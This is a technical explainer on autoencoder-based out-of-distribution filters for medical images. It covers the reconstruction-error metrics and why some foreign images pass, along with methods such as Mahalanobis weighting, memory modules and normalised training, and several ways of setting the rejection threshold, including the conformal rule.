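Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024), in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI with Model and Metric Ensembles*, ran such a test on the public collection that Meissen and colleagues used, which has scans of 800 healthy people. They trained on 720 scans and kept 80 for validation, taking the 20 middle slices of each. To make OOD images, they pasted a uniform disc with a radius of 20 to 40 pixels and a random grey value into each of the 1,600 validation slices.

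Huijben and colleagues trained autoencoders whose codes were grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 positions, with 32 numbers at each position. The smallest code had 128 numbers and the largest 8,192. The 2 × 2 network produced something like an average brain. The 4 × 4 network kept more of the individual anatomy and roughly painted over the disc, but it overfitted badly, meaning that it rebuilt its training images much better than new ones. The networks with the two largest codes reproduced the disc. The researchers continued with the 2 × 2 and 8 × 8 networks.

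For each network they computed six error maps: absolute error, the three parts of SSIM, full SSIM, and LPIPS. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each map located the disc. Random guessing would score about 0.045, since the discs cover about 4.5% of the image on average.

Absolute error did poorly, scoring 0.26 with the 2 × 2 network, which made errors all over the folds of the brain, and 0.15 with the 8 × 8 network, which rebuilt the disc. The structure term hurt the full SSIM's performance because it was so low in the folds that it masked the other two terms. The contrast term alone did much better, scoring 0.33 with the 2 × 2 network and 0.46 with the 8 × 8 network. LPIPS scored just over 0.4 with the 8 × 8 network.

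Contrast and LPIPS produced different errors, so averaging their maps removed some of the false alarms. For the 8 × 8 network, this raised the area to 0.56. Averaging both maps from both networks raised it to 0.66. These results came from networks trained for the full 100 passes through the data, whereas most researchers would have kept the versions with the lowest validation loss.

The figure of 0.66 probably overstates performance, because Huijben and colleagues chose the networks, the length of training and the scores using the same discs on which they reported it. Discs also suit the contrast term because they are uniform, which real lesions and foreign objects rarely are. A uniform disc has a standard deviation of zero, so the contrast term drops to 0.5 if the rebuilt disc has even a faint texture, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

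They then applied the combination, without further tuning, to ten kinds of artificial fault, most of which imitate MRI scanner faults. They averaged the combined map to get one score per slice. For the three local faults, they also measured how well the map located the fault. For most faults, they varied the severity and computed its rank correlation with the score, where 1 means that a worse fault always scores higher.

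| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Small disc (radius 3–30 pixels) | Located fairly well (0.50), but the mean score rose only from 0.070 to 0.078 |
| Black stripe (1–5 pixels wide) | Located badly (0.18); mean score 0.082 |
| Two patches swapped | Located best of the three (0.55) |
| Blur | Score followed severity closely (correlation 0.96) |
| Bias field (uneven brightness) | Generally detected; score followed severity closely (0.96) |
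| Noise | High scores; correlation with severity 0.75 |
| Spikes (a striped pattern over the image) | High scores; correlation with spike strength 0.81 |
| Ghosting (faint repeated copies) | High scores; correlation 0.86 with the number of ghosts, 0.18 with their strength |
| Patient motion | High scores; correlation 0.24 with rotation, 0.09 with shift |
| Elastic deformation | Correlation with the largest displacement 0.58 |

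All ten faults raised the score by a statistically significant amount, but the test compared each faulty slice with the clean version of the same slice, which a hospital would not have. Without that clean version, a rise from 0.070 to 0.078 is useful only if good slices differ from each other by less than that. Huijben and colleagues did not set a threshold or count how many whole slices a filter would have rejected. Averaging diluted the error from the small discs and stripes.

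The high scores for noise, motion, ghosting and spikes should also be discounted somewhat, because the way the researchers generated these faults changed the black background around the head, and much of the error came from there. Even so, faults that affect the whole image are generally easier to detect than local ones. This is what the arithmetic would suggest, and Huijben and colleagues kept it as a main conclusion in the journal version of December 2025.

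### Dividing each error by its normal size

The scores so far add up errors without accounting for which errors are normal. An autoencoder may always reconstruct some aspects of an image inaccurately and almost always reconstruct others accurately. A small error in an aspect it usually gets right is then more suspicious than a large error in one it always gets wrong. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) bases its score on this idea.

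Some autoencoder filters rebuild image features instead of pixels. A general-purpose image network, left unchanged, first turns each image into a list of features *z*, for example 384 numbers. A small autoencoder then learns to compress and rebuild these lists for in-distribution images. The residual is *r* = *z* − *ẑ*, where *ẑ* is the rebuilt list, and the ordinary score would be the sum of its squared entries, ‖*r*‖².

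Next they measure how the residuals of in-distribution images vary. The covariance matrix *V* records this, and its eigenvectors *u*₁, *u*₂, … are perpendicular directions in which the residuals vary without being correlated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along *u*ᵢ. Write *a*ᵢ = *u*ᵢᵀ*r* for the part of a new image's residual that lies along *u*ᵢ. Because the directions are perpendicular, the plain sum is simply Σ *a*ᵢ². Dividing each *a*ᵢ by its normal standard deviation, √λᵢ, before squaring gives the new score:

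*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² / λᵢ = *r*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*r*

This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how unusual a point is. If in-distribution residuals average zero, each term averages 1, so a typical good image scores about 384 when there are 384 features.

In an invented example with two directions, the normal variance is 4 in the first and 0.04 in the second, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2.

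| | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Plain sum | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution image | 3 | 0.1 | 9.01 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 |
| OOD image | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 + 25 = 25.25 |

The plain sum gives the good image a higher score than the OOD image, so any threshold that rejected the OOD image would also reject the good one. The weighted score is much higher for the OOD image, because its error is five standard deviations in a direction where the autoencoder is normally accurate. The good image's error of 3 is only 1.5 standard deviations, in a direction where the autoencoder is always inaccurate.

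Real residuals seem to have this shape. In microscope images of tumour tissue, Di Salvo and colleagues found that fewer than a third of the directions accounted for over 90% of the normal variance. When they compared these images with OOD images of breast cells, the ratio of OOD to normal squared residual was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the others. The weighted score beat the plain sum on all five of their test sets. *Recurrent Auto-Encoder With Multi-Resolution Ensemble and Predictive Coding* (2022) had already applied the same formula to an autoencoder for time series, after subtracting the average residual.

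The weighting can also make an OOD image harder to detect. An OOD image with residual (5, 0) would have a plain sum of 25, the largest in the example, but a weighted score of only 6.25. The score also misses any fault that doesn't change the image network's features, because such a fault leaves no residual.

Finally, the method has to estimate *V* from a limited number of images. With 384 features, *V* has 73,920 separate entries, and Di Salvo and colleagues had only 1,535 training images for their skin test. The smallest variances matter most, because the score divides by them, and they are hard to estimate from so few images. If the method were applied directly to the pixels of a 224 × 224 radiograph, *V* would have more than a billion entries.

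## Why some foreign images are rebuilt well and pass

A filter works only if the autoencoder rebuilds OOD images badly, and training it only on in-distribution images does not ensure this. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), Denouden, Salay and colleagues trained autoencoders on one handwritten digit at a time. They found that an autoencoder sometimes rebuilt other digits with less error than many examples of the digit it was trained on.

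### Zero error at any distance

Bouman and Heskes prove that this can happen in the linear case, where an autoencoder has the same errors as PCA. Let *V* be the matrix whose *d* columns are the main directions of variation in the training images. The columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. If an image *x* is a row of pixel values with the average image subtracted, the encoder computes *z* = *xV* and the decoder computes *x̂* = *zV*ᵀ.

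Now choose any *d* numbers *c* and build the image *a* = *cV*ᵀ. The network returns

*â* = *aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*

so the error is zero. The argument puts no limit on the size of *c*. To get far from the training data, start at the rebuilt version of a training image *x*ᵢ on the outer edge of the training set and move outwards by *cV*ᵀ. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from *x*ᵢ is

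‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ*VV*ᵀ‖² + ‖*c*‖²

which grows without limit as *c* grows. Because the movement is outwards, the distance to every other training image also grows without limit, while the error stays at zero.

In the earlier example with two pixels, the training images were points (*a*, *a*) with *a* between 0 and 1. If that network receives the point (100, 100), the encoder averages the two values to get 100, the decoder writes 100 twice, and the error is zero, even though the nearest training point, (1, 1), is 140 units away. The filter therefore ranks (100, 100) as more normal than the slightly noisy good image (0.6, 0.5), which had an error of 0.0025.

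A simple check on the range of pixel values would stop (100, 100), but the network can also rebuild foreign images within the permitted range. If *a* had varied only between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, the network would still perfectly rebuild (0, 0), an entirely black image, and (1, 1), an entirely white one. With more pixels and a longer code, it can also rebuild many combinations of ordinary features that never occur together in a real patient.

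### Networks that are not linear

Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. On the diagonal data, the simplest ReLU network learns the linear network's weights, plus an offset that keeps the unit switched on for every training point. The unit is still on at (100, 100), so the network rebuilds that point perfectly too. Bouman and Heskes think that larger networks often do something similar. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be no more units to switch on or off, so the network is linear from there outwards.

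In tests on artificial data with two values per point, autoencoders compressed each point to one number. A ReLU network trained on a single cluster of 100 points almost perfectly reconstructed points in an area well outside the cluster, with lower error than in much of the area that the training points occupied. Training on points along a curve produced even larger areas of this kind.

When the training data formed two clusters, the ReLU network also rebuilt points in part of the empty gap between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly fixed the problem far from the data, but they left a band between the clusters where the error was lower than for many training points. Sigmoids also make deep networks harder to train. A chest filter trained on two distinct groups of images, such as standing and bedside radiographs, could also produce low errors for images that fall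 between the groups, though these experiments did not include such a filter.

For a test on images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They then used the decoder to generate images from codes across the two-dimensional code space and measured how well the network rebuilt each one. One image shared some features with the training digits but was not recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. (These errors are presumably sums over all pixels, since a mean over values from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1.) A network trained on 0 and 1 rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its error for real 0s and 1s was at least 1.61.

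These images came from the decoder, so the experiment shows that badly misjudged images exist but not that a hospital would ever receive one. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and on the random numbers used at the start of training. In some runs the areas of low error disappeared after one pass through the data and came back after the next. Some of the generalisation was welcome, because one area of low error outside the bulk of the training data held 1s written at an unusual slant. Without OOD images to test on, a user can't tell whether their network reconstructs foreign images well. Someone may also be able to give an image a low score by deliberately altering it.

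Ordinary images can pass as well. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC was 0.175 for detecting photographs of house numbers and 0.006 for detecting images of uniform grey. Both are far worse than chance. The score for grey images means that the network rebuilt nearly all of them better than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph.

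### Rival explanations

The oldest suspected cause is that the network learns to copy its input, which some researchers call the identity shortcut, but this does not explain every failure. Cai and colleagues prove that a small enough code prevents such copying. Even when the code was too long for the proof to apply, their networks rebuilt training images better than new healthy ones, and healthy ones better than diseased ones. A network that copied everything would have shown no such differences. Bouman and Heskes found failures even with only two numbers in the code, so the identity shortcut cannot be the cause there.

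In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) attribute good reconstructions of foreign images to low-level features such as edges, which look much the same across many kinds of images. They trained one VAE with several layers of codes on pictures of clothes and another on handwritten digits. Given the same images, the two networks computed strongly correlated features in their early layers and less similar ones in later layers. The clothes network rebuilt digits surprisingly well, but when the researchers kept only the higher-level codes and let the network fill in the details from what it had learned, the rebuilt digits looked more like clothes.

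If they are right, a filter that works patch by patch, such as Salgado-Rivera and colleagues', is especially likely to pass foreign images, because small patches of a hand radiograph also show bone edges and soft tissue. Shared edges might also explain how a chest filter can accept baggage X-rays.

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points to weak activations. A ReLU network is linear within any region where the same units are on, so there it computes Γ*x* + *B* for some matrix Γ and offset *B*. The error then satisfies

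‖*x* − *x̂*‖ ≤ ‖*I* − Γ‖ ‖*x*‖ + ‖*B*‖

If the offset is small, an input with small values can therefore have only a small reconstruction error. In the extreme case, a network without offsets reconstructs an all-black image with no error.

Zhou's autoencoder rebuilds the features that a classifier computes from an image. Classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images, which can make the reconstruction error smaller too. Dividing the error by the length (norm) of the feature vector, ‖*x*‖, corrects for this. Suppose a good image has features of length 10 and an error of 2, while an OOD image has features of length 1 and an error of 0.8 (invented numbers). The OOD image has the lower plain error, but its relative error is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the good image. In Zhou's test with cropped photographs of scenes as the OOD images, dividing by the length raised the AUROC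 from 0.075 to 0.981. With resized versions of such photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.805 to 0.957, so small features were a much smaller problem there.

Finally, some images may be easy for any network to rebuild. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which presents a detector of AI-generated pictures, found that its autoencoders rebuilt plain areas more accurately than complex ones. In real photographs, the error rose with the size of the compressed file, which was used to measure complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a similar bias in networks that estimate how probable an image is. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, and the networks rated the image as more probable as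 it became smoother. The researchers proposed correcting the score by the size of the compressed image, but Havtorn and colleagues object that no single compression method suits every kind of OOD image.

These explanations can all be true of the same network, but they predict different failures:

| Explanation | Images that should pass |
|---|---|
| Identity shortcut | All images, even random noise |
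| Zero error beyond or between the training data | Exaggerated or mixed versions of training images |
| Shared low-level features | Images with familiar edges in an unfamiliar arrangement |
| Weak activations | Images that produce small values, such as very dark ones |
| Simplicity | Blank or smooth images, whether dark or bright |

The results of Yoon and colleagues help to choose between these explanations. Their plain autoencoder detected random noise perfectly, which again rules out simple copying. Its failure on uniform grey images fits the simplicity explanation best. They also trained networks on nine of the ten digits and used the missing one as the OOD class. The AUROC was 0.131 for the digit 1, a very simple shape, but it was also only 0.537 for the digit 9, which is not especially simple. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network can assemble a 9 from other digits, since a 4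 laid over a 7 looks much like one. Havtorn and colleagues' main example is less decisive, because digits on a black background are simpler than clothes and also share edges with them.

The prediction that simple images will be rebuilt well is the most worrying one for a hospital, because blank and badly blurred images are among the faults a filter should catch. Blur raised the score in Huijben and colleagues' brain scans, but that score was based on contrast and learned perceptual distance. Squared error may well fall with blur, since autoencoders produce smooth images.

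### Measuring distance in the code

The point (100, 100) has no reconstruction error but a very unusual code. Denouden and colleagues therefore add the Mahalanobis distance of the code from the average training code:

score = *D*(*z*)/σ_D + *E*(*x*)/σ_E

Here *D* is that distance, in standard deviations, and *E* is the reconstruction error. Dividing by the standard deviations σ_D and σ_E, measured on good validation images, stops either term from dominating. If the training values of *a* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the code 100 lies about 345 standard deviations from the mean, and the filter rejects it easily.

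The extra computation is small. In Denouden and colleagues' tests the distance usually helped, but in some cases it did considerable harm. These are some of their AUROCs:

| In-distribution digit | Numbers in the code | Error alone | Error and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.738 | 0.932 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.882 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.920 | 0.802 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.848 | 0.773 |

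Bouman and Heskes object that OOD images can also have codes close to those of normal data, especially where two normal classes meet. Suppose half the training images for the two-pixel network lie near (0.2, 0.2) and half near (0.8, 0.8), with none between them. The point (0.5, 0.5) has zero error, and its code is exactly the average training code, so its distance is zero too. It gets the best possible score although no training image is near it. A separate mean for each cluster would fix this example, but someone would have to find the clusters first. Denouden and colleagues tested only one class of normal images at a time and left tests with several classes for later work.

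### Memory modules

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, changed what the decoder receives. Their network learns a fixed number of typical codes *m*ᵢ, 100 of them for MNIST, and stores them in a memory. For a new image, it compares the code *z* with each stored code, gives similar ones more weight, sets small weights to zero, and passes the mixture

*ẑ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ

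to the decoder. A network trained on the digit 5 and given a 9 returned a 5, so the error was large.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the mixture can't lie outside the range of the stored codes. If the stored codes in the two-pixel example lie between 0 and 1, (100, 100) comes back as (1, 1) at most. But a mixture can still land in a gap between clusters. Dropping the small weights makes this less likely but still possible, because a mixture of only two stored codes can land there.

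The average AUROC rose modestly, from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on medical images, it raised the AUROC from 0.675 to 0.696 on the RSNA chest X-rays but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.639 on one set of brain scans. A plain autoencoder with its code size tuned on the test images did better on all four of their data sets. Yoon and colleagues and Bouman and Heskes both point out that the memory also makes it harder to rebuild good images that differ from the stored patterns. A chest filter with such a memory would probably wrongly reject more images of patients with unusual anatomy.

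*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a newer method for numerical data that learns the data's normal intervals and pulls points outside them back towards an ordinary output. Its guarantee is strongest when every value is out of range and weaker when only a few are, which the researchers consider the realistic case.

### Normalised autoencoders

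Yoon and colleagues attack the cause more directly by making training penalise low errors in the wrong places. Their normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error *E*(*x*) into a probability:

*p*(*x*) = exp(−*E*(*x*)) / Ω

The constant Ω makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1. An image can therefore become more probable only at the expense of others. In practice, each training step draws sample images from *p*, which are mostly images that the network currently rebuilds well. The step then lowers

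(average error on training images) − (average error on sampled images)

If the network has learned to rebuild blank images, such images should appear among the samples, and training will raise their reconstruction error. The two terms balance once the samples look like the training images.

This worked very well on small pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 0.963 on uniform grey and from 0.175 to 0.920 on house numbers. For the missing digit 1, it rose from 0.131 to 0.919.

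Training this way is slow and delicate because the program has to draw new samples at every step. If the sampling never reaches an area of low error, training does not correct that area. Yoon and colleagues saw this happen with a common shortcut that starts the sampling at the training images. Their photographs were also only 32 × 32 pixels, while a 224 × 224 radiograph has 49 times as many pixels.

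Physicists at the European laboratory CERN used the method to look for unusual particle jets and found further problems. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports that training is numerically unstable and can still produce a network that rebuilds outliers. The collaboration's version directly minimises the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the training data, which measures how far one set of points must move to match the other. It trained stably on simulated jets and detected a wide range of signals that a standard autoencoder missed. It still needs sampling during training, and its value for radiographs is unknown because jets are not images.

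### Training on artificial anomalies

It is also possible to make faulty images from good ones and teach the network not to reproduce them. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, take a good image *s*, alter it to get *s̃*, and let *ŝ* be the network's output for *s̃*. They add this term to the ordinary training objective:

*d*(*ŝ*, *s*) + max(0, α*d*(*s̃*, *s*) − *d*(*ŝ*, *s̃*))

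Here *d* measures distance. The first part pulls the output towards the good image. The second pushes it away from the altered one until the gap reaches α times the size of the alteration, so worse faults must produce larger errors.

Yamaç and colleagues prove that the method produces large errors for the alterations used in training, but the guarantee covers only those alterations and images close to them. The method can close the gap between two clusters only if some of the altered images fall into it. Bouman and Heskes question earlier work of this kind because it reported better detection without measuring how much of the improvement came from no longer rebuilding anomalies. A hospital would also have to decide which faults to imitate, although one attraction of an autoencoder was that nobody had to list the OOD images beforehand.

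## How the threshold is set

Every rule for choosing the threshold τ needs images whose scores are already known. These are usually a calibration set of in-distribution images that were not used to train or test the filter. Their *n* scores, in ascending order, are *s*₍₁₎ ≤ *s*₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ *s*₍ₙ₎. Some rules use only these scores, and others also need OOD images.

### A percentile of the scores

The simplest rule starts from α, the share of good images that the filter may reject, and takes the matching percentile:

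τ = *s*₍ᵣ₎, with *r* = ⌈*n*(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 200 calibration images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 190th score, and ten calibration images lie above it. The rule assumes that later good images will score like the calibration images, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Salgado-Rivera and colleagues used the 95th percentile of their validation errors. The same figure is the default in DataEval, a software library that includes a ready-made autoencoder filter.

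That software computes the percentile from the same images it uses to train the autoencoder. This requires fewer images, but autoencoders tend to rebuild their training images better than new ones, as Cai and colleagues found with theirs. The training scores, and therefore the threshold, are then too low, so the filter rejects more than 5% of new good images. The excess depends on how badly the network overfits.

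Percentiles also become unreliable far into the tail. The 99.9th percentile of 200 scores is the largest score, and another 200 images might give a very different value.

### Mean plus *k* standard deviations

Another common rule uses the mean *m* and standard deviation σ of the scores:

τ = *m* + *k*σ

One rule sets the threshold at the mean score plus *k* standard deviations. *FourStat* (2026), which presents an autoencoder for time series, traces this rule to work by Shewhart in 1930. If the scores follow a normal distribution, *k* determines the rejection rate: 15.9% for *k* = 1, 5% for *k* = 1.645 and 0.13% for *k* = 3.

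Reconstruction errors often don't follow a normal distribution. They can't fall below zero, and a few good images, such as those of patients with metal implants or unusual anatomy, may have much larger errors than the rest. The distribution then has a long tail on the right. Take these 20 invented calibration scores:

2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10, 14, 22

The mean is 6 and the standard deviation 4.75.

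| Rule | Intended rejection rate | Threshold | Scores rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 5% | 14 | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Mean + 1.645 SD | 5% | 13.8 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Mean + 1 SD | 15.9% | 10.7 | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Mean + 3 SD | 0.13% | 20.2 | 1 of 20 (5%) |

With *k* = 1 the filter rejects fewer images than intended, and with *k* = 3 it rejects many more. The small sample exaggerates a real effect. In an exponential distribution, which is also skewed to the right, 1.8% of scores lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, about 14 times the share in a normal distribution. For a distribution of any shape, at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of scores lie more than *k* standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for *k* = 3.

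The mean and standard deviation are also sensitive to stray images. Suppose the image that scored 22 had been a mislabelled knee with a score of 100. The 95th percentile would still be 14, but the mean plus three standard deviations would rise from 20 to 74. With a threshold that high, the filter could let many other bad images through.

Researchers still use this rule. *Attention Autoencoder for Generative Latent Representational Learning in Anomaly Detection* set the threshold for abnormal heartbeats one standard deviation above the mean training error, which would reject about one good heartbeat in six if the errors were normally distributed. *Wind Turbine Fault Detection Through Autoencoder-Based Neural Network and FMSA* rejected the rule because its errors were not normally distributed, and used the 99.7th percentile instead. The paper equates this with three standard deviations above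 the mean, but in a normal distribution 99.7% of values lie within three standard deviations on either side of the mean, and 99.87% lie below the upper limit. On normally distributed errors, the 99.7th percentile would therefore reject about twice as many good readings as a threshold three standard deviations above the mean.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

A hospital that wants to reject only one good image in a thousand may not have enough calibration images to read off the 99.9th percentile. It can instead fit a curve to the largest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory supplies the curve. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high enough level *u* approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ. If *p* is the share of calibration scores above *u*, the share above some higher score *t* is about

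*p* × (1 + ξ(*t* − *u*)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Setting this equal to α and solving for *t* gives the threshold:

τ = *u* + (β/ξ) × ((*p*/α)^ξ − 1)

When ξ is zero, this becomes τ = *u* + β ln(*p*/α).

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) sets *u* at the 98th percentile and fits the curve only if at least 30 scores exceed it, so it needs about 1,500 calibration scores. At its target rate of α = 1%, an ordinary percentile would still work, since 15 of the 1,500 scores lie above it. The fitted curve is more useful at smaller rates, where it is also less certain.

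Suppose a hospital has 3,000 calibration images, 60 of which exceed the 98th percentile, and wants α = 0.1%. If *u* is 0.0012 and β is 0.0002 (invented values), the threshold is 0.0018 for ξ = 0, 0.0020 for ξ = 0.2, and 0.0026 for ξ = 0.5. With only 60 scores, an estimate of ξ = 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.15, so it would be hard to tell from the data which of the three values of ξ is right.

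Someone also has to choose *u*. *C2AE* (2019), which fitted this distribution to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on photographs, describes that choice as the main difficulty. If *u* is too low, the curve fits the bulk of the scores rather than the tail, and if it is too high, too few scores remain. The method may also go wrong if the highest scores form a separate group instead of continuing smoothly from the rest, as might happen with a few patients who have large implants.

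### Tuning on known outliers

If examples of bad inputs are available, one can choose a threshold that catches them. Studies of radiotherapy plans show the drawback of this approach. A plan sets the angles, shapes and doses of the beams that will treat a tumour, and medical physicists review it before treatment. In these studies, the autoencoder takes a plan as input instead of a medical image. It learns from regular plans and flags any plan with a large reconstruction error.

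In *Unsupervised machine learning model for detecting anomalous volumetric modulated arc therapy plans*, Huang, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 652 regular and 25 anomalous treatment plans for lung cancer. They chose the highest threshold that still flagged every anomalous plan. At that threshold, the filter also flagged 20.6% of the regular plans in the test set, and fewer than half of the plans it flagged were anomalous.

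This rule gave a worse result than the AUROC of 0.964 might suggest, because it sets the threshold just below the lowest-scoring anomaly, so the threshold depends on a single plan. When Huang and colleagues scored only the errors in the beam shapes, the AUROC was 0.819 and the same rule flagged 80.9% of regular plans. With only the errors in dose, the AUROC was 0.855 and the rule flagged 74.8%.

The paper describes the threshold as coming from the distribution of training errors, but its rule also required every known anomaly to be caught. All 25 anomalous plans were in the test set, so the threshold must have depended on them. The perfect detection rate therefore follows from the rule and is not evidence of performance on new plans. *Anomaly detection in radiotherapy plans using deep autoencoder networks*, an earlier study, had the same requirement and chose the threshold from the errors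 of all its data.

Fan, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review*, kept the requirement but chose the threshold on separate validation data. They had 558 normal and 18 anomalous plans, and split the anomalous ones 1 to 2 between validation and testing, which left about six for setting the threshold and twelve for testing it. The filter caught all the test anomalies and flagged 10% of normal plans on average, although this varied widely over five rounds of testing (0.10 ± 0.16). They accept the extra work for physicists because an anomalous plan can do irreversible harm.

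A threshold that catches every known anomaly can still miss the next one, even if it is of the same kind. Suppose the threshold is the lowest score among the 25 known anomalies, and a new one comes from the same source. Each of the 26 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new one has a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of falling below the threshold. With six known anomalies, the chance is 1/7, or about 14%.

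There is no such figure for other kinds of anomaly. If a hospital tunes a chest filter on holiday photographs that score between 40 and 90, a threshold of 39 rejects all of them and none of the 20 good images in the earlier example. But a side view of a chest that scores 25 would pass. If the hospital had tuned the filter on side views, it would have chosen a lower threshold.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) pointed out in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that the outliers used to develop an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector of any kind may differ from those that turn up in use. They recommended using three data sets, so that the test outliers come from a different source than the tuning outliers. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that detectors' performance can vary significantly with the outlier set used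 to tune them.

Published comparisons often set a new threshold for each out-of-distribution (OOD) data set, which hides the problem. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticizes this practice because a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all inputs.

### Minimising the expected cost

Fan and colleagues' argument about irreversible harm is really about costs, and it is possible to put those costs into the rule. Let π be the share of incoming images that are OOD, *c*_R the cost of a false rejection and *c*_A the cost of a false acceptance. The expected cost per image is

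*C*(τ) = (1 − π) × *c*_R × (false rejection rate) + π × *c*_A × (false acceptance rate)

The false rejection and false acceptance rates both depend on τ, and the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected loss per image. Suppose 1% of images are OOD and a false rejection has a loss of 1. One threshold rejects 5% of in-distribution images and accepts 16% of OOD images, while a higher one rejects 1% and accepts 40%. If a false acceptance has a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.066 at the lower threshold and 0.050 at the higher one, so the higher threshold is better. If a false acceptance has a loss of 100, the expected losses are 0.21 and 0.41, so the lower threshold is better.

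To find the best decision at each score *s*, compare how common that score is among OOD images, *p*_O(*s*), and among good ones, *p*_I(*s*). Rejecting is cheaper when

*p*_O(*s*)/*p*_I(*s*) > (1 − π)*c*_R / (π*c*_A)

With 1% OOD images and a cost ratio of 10, the right-hand side is 9.9, so the filter should reject an image only if its score is at least about ten times as common among OOD images as among good ones.

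This gives a single threshold only if the ratio rises steadily with the score. If a filter received many OOD images that it reconstructed unusually well, like the plain grey ones in Yoon and colleagues' test, the rule with the lowest expected loss would reject very low scores as well as very high ones.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives a more general form of the best rule, which includes the risk of a wrong diagnosis on a good image. This rule adds that risk to a multiple of the ratio of OOD to in-distribution density, and rejects the image if the sum exceeds the penalty for a false rejection. Reconstruction error doesn't directly measure the risk or the ratio. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also derives a threshold that depends on the share of OOD images and on the penalties for rejecting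 a good image and accepting an OOD one.

A hospital rarely knows these numbers, and the best threshold can depend heavily on them. *Label leakage unmasked* varied the weight given to a missed case relative to a false alarm for a classifier that screens for autism. The best threshold was a predicted probability of 0.48 when the two errors had equal weight, 0.14 when a missed case had five times the weight of a false alarm, and 0.02 when it had ten times the weight.

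Some researchers avoid stating error costs by choosing the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For a filter, this is the same as minimising the sum of the false rejection and false acceptance rates. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* shows that the index implies a cost ratio that depends on how common the condition is. If 1% of images are OOD, a false acceptance has 99 times the weight of a false rejection, and if 10% are OOD, it has nine times the weight. Few hospitals would set the relative costs of the two errors by how common OOD images are.

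### The conformal rule

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents a software package, notes that with standard methods the false alarm rate behind a threshold is typically unclear until the system is in use. Conformal methods address this with a small change to the percentile rule:

τ = *s*₍ᵣ₎, with *r* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The extra 1 stands for the new image. Suppose the new image is in-distribution, and put its score together with the *n* calibration scores. If there are no ties and all *n* + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. It exceeds *s*₍ᵣ₎ only if its rank is *r* + 1 or higher. There are *n* + 1 − *r* such ranks, so

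P(false rejection) = (*n* + 1 − *r*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

This holds for any autoencoder, any score and any shape of distribution. (Ties can only make false rejections rarer.)

For the 20 invented scores and α = 5%, *r* is ⌈19.95⌉ = 20, so the threshold is the largest score, 22. A new good image exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. The ordinary 95th percentile was the 19th-lowest score, 14, which rejected exactly 5% of the calibration images, but a new good image exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With thousands of calibration images, the two rules give nearly the same threshold.

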